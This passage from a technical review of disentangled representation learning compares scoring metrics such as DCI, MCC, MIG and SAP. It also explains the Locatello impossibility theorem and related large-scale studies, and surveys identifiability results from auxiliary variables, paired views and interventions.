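**Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).** Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a model called a probe to predict the factors from the code. The probe also gives the importance Rᵢⱼ of unit i for factor j. The first two scores are

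- Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the unit's total importance for all factors
- Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log_L Qᵢⱼ, where Qᵢⱼ is Rᵢⱼ divided by the total importance of all units for the factor

Disentanglement measures modularity and is the average of Dᵢ, weighted by each unit's share of total importance. Completeness measures compactness and is the unweighted average of Cⱼ. Informativeness is now usually 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

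A disentanglement score can depend as much on the probe as on the model. On pictures of a teapot, a β-VAE scored 0.66 when the probe was a lasso (a linear regression that sets many weights to zero) and 0.90 when it was a random forest (which averages many decision trees).

**Mean correlation coefficient (MCC).** This score is common in research on recovering true latent variables. *CausalVerse* (2025) gives the formula

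MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(vⱼ, c_π(j))|

where π assigns a different unit to each factor so that the total is as large as possible. Units without a factor do not count.

MIG and SAP measure compactness but not modularity. A single unit could store position in the first two digits of its value and hue in the last two. If the other units were inactive and the mutual information were computed exactly, this code would have a perfect MIG, even though its only active unit mixes both factors.

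### Four units for two factors

Suppose units 1 and 2 are equally important for factor A and irrelevant to factor B, while units 3 and 4 are equally important for B and irrelevant to A.

- **Disentanglement is 1.** All of unit 1's importance is for A, so D₁ = 1 + 1 × log₂ 1 = 1, and the same holds for the other units.
- **Completeness is 0.5.** Factor A divides its importance equally between two of the four units, so C = 1 − log₄ 2 = 0.5. The same holds for B.
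- **MIG is 0** if the two units of each pair carry equal information, because the best and second-best units tie.

The same code therefore scores 1, 0.5 or 0. Completeness also depends on the size of the whole code. With four factors and eight units, it rises to 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67, although each factor is still split across two units.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested two versions of an eight-unit code of this kind, with four angles as its factors. One stored each angle θ twice, and the other stored its cosine and sine, as code 2 does with hue.

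| Score | (θ, θ) | (cos θ, sin θ) |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FactorVAE score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Modularity score | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI disentanglement, random forest | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DCI completeness, random forest | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DCI completeness, lasso | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SAP | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| MIG | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The duplicated code gets a perfect completeness score with the lasso because the lasso uses only one of the two copies. MIG is 0 whether each factor has two copies or four, so it cannot distinguish slight from severe splitting.

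The SAP score of 0.6 for the circular pair depends on where the angle's scale starts. If angles run from 0 to 360 degrees, a linear regression on sin θ explains 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in θ, and one on cos θ explains none. If the scale started at 45 degrees instead, each would explain 30% and the SAP score would be 0, even though the code was the same.

### Is splitting a factor a fault?

In Eastwood and Williams's ideal code, each factor matches exactly one unit, and any surplus units are inactive. They report disentanglement and completeness separately, so a reader can ignore completeness. They concede that a single unit with a standard normal prior cannot accurately represent a factor that lies on a circle.

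Ridgeway and Mozer agree that compact codes are easier to interpret, but they do not consider compactness part of disentanglement, for two reasons. A single-unit code for angles has a jump, which the pair (sin θ, cos θ) avoids. And redundant units give training many equivalent solutions, so it is less likely to get stuck in a poor one. The symmetry-based definition of Higgins and colleagues also allows a factor to have several dimensions.

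Carbonneau and colleagues also point out that, in practice, measuring compactness fairly requires breaking every factor into parts that can each be described by one number. For a speaker's voice, these might include pitch and speech rate, but even experts don't have a complete list. Modularity can still show whether the voice has its own part of the code.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) argue against splitting a factor across units in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*. They use the term "factor disintegration" for cases where several statistically independent units represent one factor. When they trained a VAE on Shapes3D with penalties that made its units nearly independent, object hue ended up in two units. In separate linear regressions, one unit explained 23% of the variance in hue and the other explained 17%. SAP averages the gap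 between the two most predictive units for each factor. That gap was only 0.06 for hue, compared with 0.97 for viewing angle, which had its own unit.

Two independent units can jointly encode one factor, as two digits encode a number. If 100 equally common hues are numbered 00 to 99, the hue determines both digits, but knowing the first digit does not help predict the second. The total correlation between the digits is zero, so a penalty on dependence does not discourage splitting a factor across units. Cheng and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between independence and compactness.

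Hue is an awkward example for Cheng and colleagues' argument, because a continuous code for it needs at least two units. The digits and the circular pair both use two units, so completeness penalises them equally. But the circular pair keeps similar hues close together, while the digits jump between neighbouring hues, from 09 to 10 and from 99 to 00. A fairer score would compare the number of units with the minimum the factor needs, and separately test whether similar values have similar codes. The fault they describe is real when a factor such as size, which one unit can encode, takes up several units for no benefit.

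Low completeness alone therefore does not show that a code is bad. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee et al., 2025) found the same combination of high disentanglement and low completeness in sparse autoencoder features.

### Rotated codes and ease of use

The randomly mixed code of Yang and colleagues had a low disentanglement score even though linear models could read out its factors. As an extreme case, suppose two units store independent factors A and B, which have equal variance, as A + B and A − B. Both units matter equally for both factors, so disentanglement and completeness are 0. A linear model can still recover both factors, because A is half the sum of the units and B is half their difference. Code 3 would lose points for the same reason.

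Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, therefore added a score for how easily a probe can use the code. They train probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the test error of each. For one factor,

E = 1 − (area between the error curve and its lowest point) / [½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)]

where ℓ_b is the error from always guessing the average and ℓ* is the lowest possible error, usually 0. This explicitness score is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity grows. Informativeness measures only how low the error can get.

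If linear probes count as the simplest kind, the code (A + B, A − B) has an explicitness of 1. Code 3 also scores 1 if the probe has to predict position and the cosine and sine of hue. Code 4, the nonlinear mixture, would score lower.

Larger codes can also be easier to use. On photographs of a robot arm, an autoencoder with 10 units had an informativeness of 0.99 and an explicitness of 0.72. With 500 units, the scores were 1.0 and 0.93. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also report size, the number of factors divided by the number of units, so that readers can see how large a code the improvement required.

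### How far the scores agree

For *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and compared how different scores ranked them. On dSprites and two of its variants, most scores had strong rank correlations, with modularity the main exception. The correlations were mild on the other data sets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed well with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

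Scores that usually agree can still rank two models in opposite orders. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77, while the other had 0.33 and 0.94.

Part of the agreement between scores comes from how they estimate the table of units and factors. When Locatello and colleagues applied different formulas to the same table, MIG, SAP and completeness agreed strongly, while MIG and SAP agreed less with disentanglement, as expected if the first three measure compactness. The models also tended to either store each factor in one unit or mix many factors across many units, and the two kinds of score tend to agree in both cases. Clean blocks, which would separate the two kinds, were less common, so the correlations are weak evidence of how the scores treat them.

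In a smaller test, Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of settings on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. They compared how the scores ranked the models using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The correlations were often weak and sometimes negative, so researchers using different scores would have chosen different models. They recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning. They also advise reporting each property and each factor separately.

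### Correlated factors, surplus units and small samples

MCC is still the most common score in some areas. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields concerned with recovering true latent variables. MCC was the main score in 25 papers, R² in nine and DCI in two. Here, R² is the share of variance in the factors that a regression on the whole code explains.

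Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on codes they had constructed, so they knew what each score should be. MCC penalised blocks even when the factors were fully recoverable. It was about 0.85 when each factor had a sine unit and a cosine unit, and about 0.65 when each factor had ten units, each active for one part of the factor's range. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in both cases.

MCC also gives mixed codes higher scores when the factors are correlated. Suppose two units store 2A + B and A + 2B, and both factors have variance 1. If A and B are independent, MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.99, although the units mix the factors in the same way. In the tests by Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for a mixed code.

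DCI disentanglement has a different weakness, which is that surplus units alone can make a code look disentangled. For linearly mixed codes, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

Small samples are another problem, because with enough units, some unit will correlate with a factor by chance. In one test with half as many units as samples, pure noise got an MCC score of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once there is more than one unit for every ten samples. Testing 4,096 units on a few hundred sentences would far exceed that limit. They recommend also scoring a random code of the same size.

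R² performed well with both correlated factors and random codes. But it measures only whether the factors can be recovered from the whole code, so it cannot distinguish factors encoded in separate units from factors mixed linearly across units.

These problems make some recent results hard to interpret. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports that a model's average DCI score on Shapes3D fell from 0.837 to about 0.80 when some factors were correlated. Correlation can lower the score even if the code stays the same, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model separated the factors less well.

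*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes T-MEX, a score designed for factors that depend on each other. A researcher first states which factors each part of the code should depend on. Statistical tests then check for each dependence, controlling for the other factors, and the score compares the results with the stated pattern. For example, a unit that encodes a fruit's ripeness may correlate with colour, but should carry no further information about colour once ripeness is known. Each part can be a block of units, so T-MEX does not require one unit per factor. But it depends on the reliability of the tests, and it fully met none of the four requirements that Joshi and colleagues set for a good score.

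### Scores for directions and subspaces

Other recent scores do not depend on individual units, so rotating a code does not affect them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) finds a direction in activation space for each concept and measures the angles between directions. A concept scores 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others and 0 if they all point the same way. This score suits concepts that each have one direction, but it penalises superposition even when the network can separate the concepts.

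*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) measures how the code changes when each factor changes slightly. For the disc, let a be the rate at which the code vector changes with position, and b the rate at which it changes with hue. The score is

1 − |a · b| / (|a|² + |b|²)

averaged over positions and hues. Codes 2 and 3 both score 1, because changes in position and hue move the code in perpendicular directions. Code 4 scores about 0.68, which is worse than it sounds because the formula cannot give less than 0.5.

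The score measures only the effects of small changes, so it can also be too high. If position p is always positive, the code (p cos h, p sin h) stores hue h as an angle and position as the distance from the centre. Small changes in hue and position always move the code in perpendicular directions, so it scores 1, although both units mix the factors and neither factor has its own subspace.

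## Whether factors can be recovered from unlabelled data alone

The β-VAE and its successors rely on independent units as a substitute for labelled factors. A theorem published in 2019 shows that independence cannot guarantee that the units match the true factors, and an experiment in the same paper found the methods unreliable in practice.

### Two sources and a rotation

Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, determine every picture in a data set, and each follows a standard normal distribution. A learner sees the pictures but never the factors. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

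y₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the pair (y₁, y₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). But each new variable mixes the two factors. If z₁ rises from 0 to 1 while z₂ stays at 0, the new pair moves from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71).

A decoder can undo this rotation, as it can with a VAE's codes, so both models generate the same pictures with the same probabilities. Even with unlimited data, we cannot tell which pair is the true one. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*.

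If the data are a linear mixture of the factors, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors by assuming that they are independent and not normally distributed. For example, two independent uniform variables fill a square. Rotating them by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the new coordinates depend on each other, because one must be zero when the other is at its extreme. ICA can detect this dependence and reverse the rotation.

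This solution fails if the mixture can be nonlinear. Georges Darmois showed in 1952 how to turn any two variables into independent ones. For example, people's height and foot length are correlated. Replacing each person's foot length with its percentile among people of the same height gives a variable that is independent of height, because the percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height. The same method can start from any other function of height and foot length, such as their sum, and produce a second variable independent of it.

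Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) generalised this construction in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* and proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. Their procedure adds one variable at a time and makes each independent of all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) compares this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

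### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) brought this argument to disentanglement in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their theorem covers any two or more independent factors z whose joint density is the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
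- every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z, almost everywhere.

The proof extends the rotation to other distributions by mapping each factor to a normal variable first:

1. Replace each factor's value with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Call this map g.
2. Turn each uniform value into a standard normal one with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Call this map h.
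3. Multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entries, such as a 45-degree rotation. The variables stay independent and standard normal.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distributions.

The whole function is f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z)))). Using a different matrix A gives a different f, so there are infinitely many.

Suppose a disc's position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0) after step 2, stays there under the rotation, and returns to (0.5, 0.5) after step 4. If the position rises to 0.84 and the size stays the same, step 2 gives (1, 0), the rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and step 4 gives (0.76, 0.76). Both new variables have changed, although only the disc's position did. The shape of the data doesn't reveal this mixing, because f maps the square onto itself, whereas a plain rotation would turn it into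 a diamond.

A code that matches position and size is therefore entangled with respect to f(position, size), and a code that matches f(position, size) is entangled with respect to position and size. Since the pictures are the same whichever pair is the true one, no unsupervised method can recover the right pair in both cases. Measuring total correlation doesn't help, because it is zero for both pairs.

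Giving each factor a block of units doesn't avoid the problem, since every entry of f(z) depends on all the factors. Giving each factor a subspace helps only with plain rotations, which leave the subspaces intact, as in code 3. But rotating each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre also preserves the distribution of independent standard normal factors. This mixes the factors nonlinearly, so they no longer have separate subspaces.

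### What follows from the theorem

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires assumptions, or inductive biases, about both the model and the data. The model must be built to favour one of the many solutions that fit equally well, and the data must be such that this solution is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that more unlabelled data cannot replace these assumptions.

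The theorem covers arbitrary data, including data whose true factors would seem bizarre, so it does not show that unsupervised methods must fail on real pictures. If the entangled pair in the disc example were the true factors, a single factor would move the disc and change its size at once. A method biased toward simpler explanations might correctly reject that pair, but the theorem means that this bias has to come from something other than the independence of the factors.

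The theorem assumes that the factors are independent, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It doesn't apply if the training data includes the true factor values of some pictures.

### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods had suitable inductive biases by training six of them: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. They ran each method at six regularisation strengths (such as values of β) with 50 random seeds on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had ten latents and the same network architecture. The data sets included dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and a version of dSprites with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*.

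No method was consistently the best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and the method and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which often made a run with a poor setting score higher than one with a good setting. The strengths were fixed in advance, so some methods might have done better with values outside the tested range.

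Choosing the right run therefore matters a lot, but it proved difficult without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective and total correlation had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also took the setting that scored best in one case and used it in another, with a new seed. The table shows how often the resulting model scored at least as well as a randomly chosen one.

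| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The 80.7% figure requires labels for the data set being used. For a new, unlabelled data set, the relevant figures are in the right-hand column, where the chosen settings did little better than chance. Even with a good setting, there is still no way to tell from the setting which random seeds will give good results.

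Most of the penalties apply to the noisy samples z = μ + σε, but researchers usually take the means μ as the code. The study also found that stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of z less correlated but those of μ more correlated. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariance of the means directly.

Noise added by the encoder can hide a correlation between latents. Suppose two latents have means with variance 0.01 and correlation 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.99 to each. The noise leaves the covariance at 0.009 but raises each variance to 1, so the correlation between the samples is only 0.009. A penalty on the samples would barely reflect the strong correlation between the means.

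The same study found no reliable sign that more disentangled codes let later tasks learn from fewer examples.

### Hidden preferences and a few labels

One reply to the theorem is that VAEs already have a useful bias. Rolínek and colleagues showed that the encoder's diagonal covariance matrix favours latents that change the picture in perpendicular directions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* argues that this helps explain why VAEs often succeed on synthetic data, where the true factors may have the same property. It proves that factors with this property can be recovered without labels under further assumptions, and presents the proof as a challenge to the impossibility claim. The two results are compatible because the proof restricts the data and the theorem does not.

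The 12,000-model study suggests that the VAE's inductive bias is too weak to rely on. It provides less evidence about biases that come from the network architecture, because every model had the same architecture.

Another reply is to use a few labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained more than 52,000 models to study this approach in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. In the first part of the study, they trained models without labels, then used either 100 or 1,000 labelled pictures to choose among them. A hundred pictures are 0.01% of the dSprites dataset and 0.5% of the Cars3D dataset.

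MIG and DCI disentanglement, calculated from 100 labelled pictures, generally agreed well with most scores calculated from 10,000. SAP was less reliable with 100 labels, partly because it has to train classifiers, which is hard for a factor with as many values as the type of car in Cars3D. Imprecise labels also worked:

- Sorting each factor's values into at most five bins did little harm.
- Replacing 10% of the labels with random values had only a slight effect.
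- Labelling only two factors weakened the agreement, though it remained high.

They therefore advise labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely. In the second part, they added the labels to the training objective. With as few as 100 labels, this produced better codes than using labels only to select a model.

Using labels is a practical solution, but it means no longer learning from unlabelled data alone. Locatello and colleagues point out that picking a good run by looking at its pictures is also a form of supervision and should be reported as such. Labels are also hard to obtain where people cannot interpret the data or do not know the factors.

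In 2019, Sunny Duan and colleagues proposed a way to select models without labels. It assumes that disentangled models resemble one another, apart from the order and sign of their units, while entangled models can mix the factors in many different ways. A model that resembles others trained from different seeds is therefore more likely to be disentangled. This can help reject runs that fail because of an unlucky seed. But if a method's inductive biases don't suit the data, its runs could all learn the same wrong factors, so similarity between runs doesn't prove that a model has recovered the true ones. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues mention this heuristic as worth exploring but still call unsupervised model selection an open problem.

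### When the factors are correlated

The theorem shows that independence is not enough to identify the true factors. When the factors are correlated, requiring independence can favour the wrong ones. In Darmois's construction, for example, height is independent of a person's foot-length percentile among people of the same height, although height and foot length are correlated. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that, in general, the construction produces independent components even if the sources are dependent.

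Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a stronger result in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If the true factors are dependent but the model's prior treats its latents as independent, the model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its code is entangled. For example, a disentangled model would generate height and foot size independently, so it would produce tall people with tiny feet more often than they appear in the data.

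Suppose height A and foot length B are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9. A model with two independent latents, one for A and one for B, falls at least 0.83 nats per picture short of the best possible log-likelihood. A + B and A − B are independent, so a model with latents proportional to them avoids this shortfall. One latent then represents overall size and the other how large the feet are relative to height.

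Träuble and colleagues introduced correlations between pairs of factors and trained six VAE methods on the resulting data, with 4,260 models in the whole study. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in Shapes3D, the models typically learned two latents that each encoded both factors. One latent followed the main line of the correlation, and the other encoded departures from it.

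The table shows how entangled each correlated pair was at the strongest correlation. Higher values mean that the two factors are harder to separate.

| Data set and correlated pair | Correlated pair | Median of other pairs | Same pair, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
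| MPI3D: two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect was large only on Shapes3D, where it fell to 0.13 at the weakest correlation tested. Standard scores averaged over all factors did not reveal the problem, because the other factors remained well separated.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the code. An entangled code is the better model for generating more pictures like the training data. Träuble and colleagues want separate factors because a correlation may not hold elsewhere, for example in people of a different age or sex, and because people can easily imagine someone's feet growing while their height stays the same.

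The entangled codes were still useful. One model trained on the correlated Shapes3D data could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, and its codes for these combinations extended the pattern of the training codes in a regular way. A linear regression trained on 100 labelled pictures could largely separate the two factors, reducing the average entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17. This correction failed in some cases, for instance with some factors that have no natural order, such as colour.

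Łazęcka (2026) proves in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that forcing latents to be independent makes them match correlated factors less closely, even when training uses labels that give the factors' values. In the example of height and foot length, two uncorrelated units that are weighted sums of these factors can have an average correlation of at most 0.85 with the factors they are meant to represent. At that maximum, each unit also has a correlation of 0.53 with the other factor.

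Hu and Chen (2026) study a less visible kind of correlation in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*. Suppose a model has to recognise activities from sensor data and represent activity and the user's identity in separate codes. If some users run more than others, the two factors are dependent, and codes that fully determined them would have to be as dependent as the factors. Requiring the codes to be independent therefore loses information.

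An existing remedy requires independence only among examples of the same activity. But "walking" includes strolling and brisk walking, and if one user rarely walks briskly, the requirement removes information about walking style that the model needs to tell a brisk walk from a run. Hu and Chen's method uses clustering to look for such subtypes and requires independence only within each one. Across seven data sets, it improved accuracy by an average of 7.8% over the best competing method. It still needs activity and user labels, so its results are not evidence that correlated factors can be recovered without supervision.

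### Unsupervised methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still accept the theorem and have recently been looking for better assumptions than independence. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) starts from the 1999 result and studies the case where an extra observed variable provides the missing structure.

Some methods replace independence with the weaker assumption that every combination of factor values can occur, however rarely. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* illustrates this with a ball on a field. One could describe its position by two coordinates, x and y, or by its distance and angle from the centre. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so the assumption fits x and y better. On a ring-shaped track, it would fit distance and angle better. The choice of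 description therefore depends on which positions the data include.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* turns the same assumption into a training method. The method combines the codes of two pictures into a new code, taking each latent from one picture or the other. Training rewards the model if the new code decodes to a picture that is realistic according to a separate diffusion model, and if encoding that picture gives back the same code. The method had the best DCI scores in the paper's comparison with other methods for separating properties such as colour and shape.

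These two tests do not rule out the theorem's counterexample. The entangled variables f(z) have the same distribution as the independent factors z, so the method can also swap them freely, decode them into realistic pictures and recover them with the encoder. If the method finds the true factors in such data, other biases must contribute, perhaps from its network architecture.

Results also still depend on the random seed, as Rasal and colleagues found with diffusion autoencoders. *What We Don't C* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods still typically need the true factors for validation. Good results on Shapes3D therefore show that a method can find that dataset's factors, but someone with unlabelled medical scans has no dependable way to tell which run, if any, has found the factors in the scans.

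## What added information allows recovery, of single factors or only of groups

Unlabelled pictures are not enough to identify the factors that produced them if the only assumption is that those factors are independent. Every proof of recovery therefore adds extra data or a restriction on how the factors produce the pictures. Some additions make it possible to recover each factor separately, while others allow recovery only of groups, with the factors within each group still mixed together.

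### Three grades of recovery

A model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its latent variables up to stated, harmless changes. Let z₁, …, z_d be the true factors and ẑ the learned code. Proofs differ in the changes they allow:

- **Single units:** ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)). Each unit is an invertible function of one factor, and π may reorder the factors. Stricter versions allow only rescaling or a change of sign.
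- **Blocks:** each block of units is an invertible function of one block of factors. Inside a block, the factors may be mixed in any way that keeps the information.
- **Linear map:** ẑ = Az, where A is an invertible matrix. The code spans the right space, but its axes are arbitrary.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two grades and describes recovery of blocks as weaker but often more realistic. Suppose a disc varies in horizontal position x, vertical position y and size s. For each grade, the table gives a code that counts as correct.

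| Grade | Accepted code | Matching view |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | (−2y, x³, s) | one unit per factor |
| Blocks {x, y} and {s} | (x + y², x + y² + y, s) | one block per factor |
| Linear map | (x + y + s, x − y, y − s) | shared units, separated afterwards |

The block grade is not simply halfway between the other two. In the block example, size has its own unit, but no weighted sum of the units equals x. No factor has its own unit in the linear example, but a weighted sum can read out each one. For instance, adding the first unit, the third unit and twice the second gives 3x.

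The linear grade suits the third view because someone still has to find the factors' directions afterwards. It does not cover superposition, because a square matrix allows no more factors than units.

### Settings that change the factors

One kind of added information is an auxiliary variable u, such as a time segment or a recording session, that changes how the factors are distributed. Rotating the same two normal sources z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees gives a pair whose covariance is half the difference between the sources' variances. In a segment where both variances are 1, the covariance is 0 and the rotation cannot be detected. If z₁ has variance 4 in another segment and z₂ still has variance 1, the covariance there is 1.5, so the rotated pair is no longer independent.

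One segment is not enough to separate the two sources, because a code could rescale them to the same variance and then rotate them. A second segment with a different variance ratio rules this out.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a method. They divide a time series into segments and train a network to identify which segment a sample came from, which requires it to represent what changes between segments. Linear ICA then separates the learned features into sources, recovering each up to its own transformation, which may lose information such as the source's sign. The paper gave the first general proof of recovery for nonlinear ICA.

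The iVAE, from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), builds the auxiliary variable u into a VAE. Its prior is p(z|u) instead of p(z), so the latents are independent only once u is known. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood, as in any VAE, whereas the earlier methods relied on more heuristic tasks such as classifying segments.

The usual proof requires many distinct settings of u. If each of d factors has a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on u, every setting has 2d parameters. The differences between settings must span all 2d dimensions, which takes at least 2d + 1 settings, or 21 for ten factors. The settings must affect the factors differently. If they always scale two variances by the same amount, their ratio never changes and the two factors can stay mixed.

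### Pairs and altered copies

Pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors can also separate those factors, even without labels for which ones changed. Li and colleagues class this as an invariance constraint, in which training penalises differences between the two codes on the units that the pair should share. Suppose each pair of pictures differs in either the disc's x or y position. The code (x, y) changes in one unit per pair, but the code (x + y, x − y) changes in two, so the penalty favours the first. If x and y always changed together, both codes would change in two units, and the pairs would identify x and y only as a group.

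Self-supervised networks such as BYOL learn from pairs of copies of one picture, altered at random, for example by cropping it or shifting its colours. In 2021 von Kügelgen and colleagues gave conditions under which this training recovers the "content", the factors that the alterations preserve, and separates it from the "style", the factors that they change. But it recovers the content factors only as a group, because every pair shares all of them, so no pair distinguishes one from another.

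Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, shows how to design the alterations so that they do. Each source picture gets a recorded strength, which controls how much its copies vary around a stable average. For factor j and picture i, with strength sᵢ,

log variance = b₀ⱼ + bⱼsᵢ

The slope bⱼ distinguishes one factor from another. If horizontal position has slope 1 and vertical position slope 2, raising the strength from 0 to 1 multiplies their variances by 2.7 and 7.4. The ratio of the variances therefore changes between pictures, which rules out mixtures in the same way as the time segments do. One strength can separate many factors if their slopes differ. Factors with equal slopes are recovered only as a block, so the designer's choice of slopes determines whether single factors or only groups can be recovered.

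The proof assumes that the content factors of a picture's copies are independent and normally distributed, and that the decoder is smooth, invertible and free of noise. The source pictures must also cover every pairing of content and strength.

Smith tested the method on dSprites, using shifts and zooms that targeted the two positions and size. The network was not given the pairing of alterations with units. When the strength of these alterations did not vary, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between units and factors was 0.84. Moderate variation raised it to 0.93, while the R² for predicting the factors from the whole code fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. The extra information therefore changed the axes of the code more than its content. With still larger variation, MCC dropped to 0.58 and R² to 0.39, possibly because the shifts were too large.

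A further experiment on Shapes3D gave each of three hues a pair of units with equal slopes, since hue is circular. On average, a pair predicted its own hue with an R² of 0.50 and the other hues with an R² of −0.12, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Without variation in strength, the R² for a pair's own hue was 0.14. So the design produces blocks, though imperfect ones. In both experiments, the alterations targeted factors that Smith already knew.

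### Interventions on causes

Causal representation learning looks for latent variables that influence one another, such as a fruit's ripeness and colour, along with the graph of these influences. Its added information comes from interventions, which change how some of the variables get their values. A "hard" intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes and draws its value from a new distribution, while a "soft" one only alters the dependence.

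The strongest general proofs recover each variable separately, but they ask for a lot:

- Each intervention is hard and changes exactly one variable.
- Every variable has two matched interventions with sufficiently different effects.
- The samples are independent, and the number of variables is known.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) drops the first two requirements but recovers only a block of variables as a group. Interventions may be soft, may change several variables at once and need not be paired. The block consists of all the variables that any intervention targets, and it must include the direct causes of its members. The interventions must also differ enough to reveal every direction in the block, which takes at least as many interventions as the block has variables.

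The method uses the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density. An intervention changes only the terms of the density that involve its targets and their direct causes, so the difference between the scores before and after it is zero for every variable outside the block. Training looks for a code whose score differences are also zero outside a designated set of units. If the code also reconstructs the data perfectly, the designated units encode all the variables in the block and no others. The condition does not determine how the variables are arranged inside the block.

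Acartürk and colleagues applied these ideas to pictures of a simulated robot arm with six joints. They began with data that met the stricter requirements and used an older method to recover each joint's angle. The squared error, averaged over the joints, was 0.105 square radians. RoboPEPP, a supervised system, had an error of 0.153 with labels for 1% of the data, 0.081 with 5% and 0.006 with all of it. The unsupervised method still needed 1,000 samples to convert its units into angles.

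They then used videos of the moving arm, in which frames depend on one another and moving one joint also disturbs the rest. With 32 units and no score penalty, the designated block explained 23% of the variance in the joint angles, and the whole code explained 77%. With the penalty, the figures were 61% and 67%. The penalty therefore moved most of the available information into the designated block but reduced the total. Neither experiment tests the block theorem under only its own weaker conditions, because the videos violate those conditions and the still pictures tested single-variable recovery.

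### Actions that measure without changing

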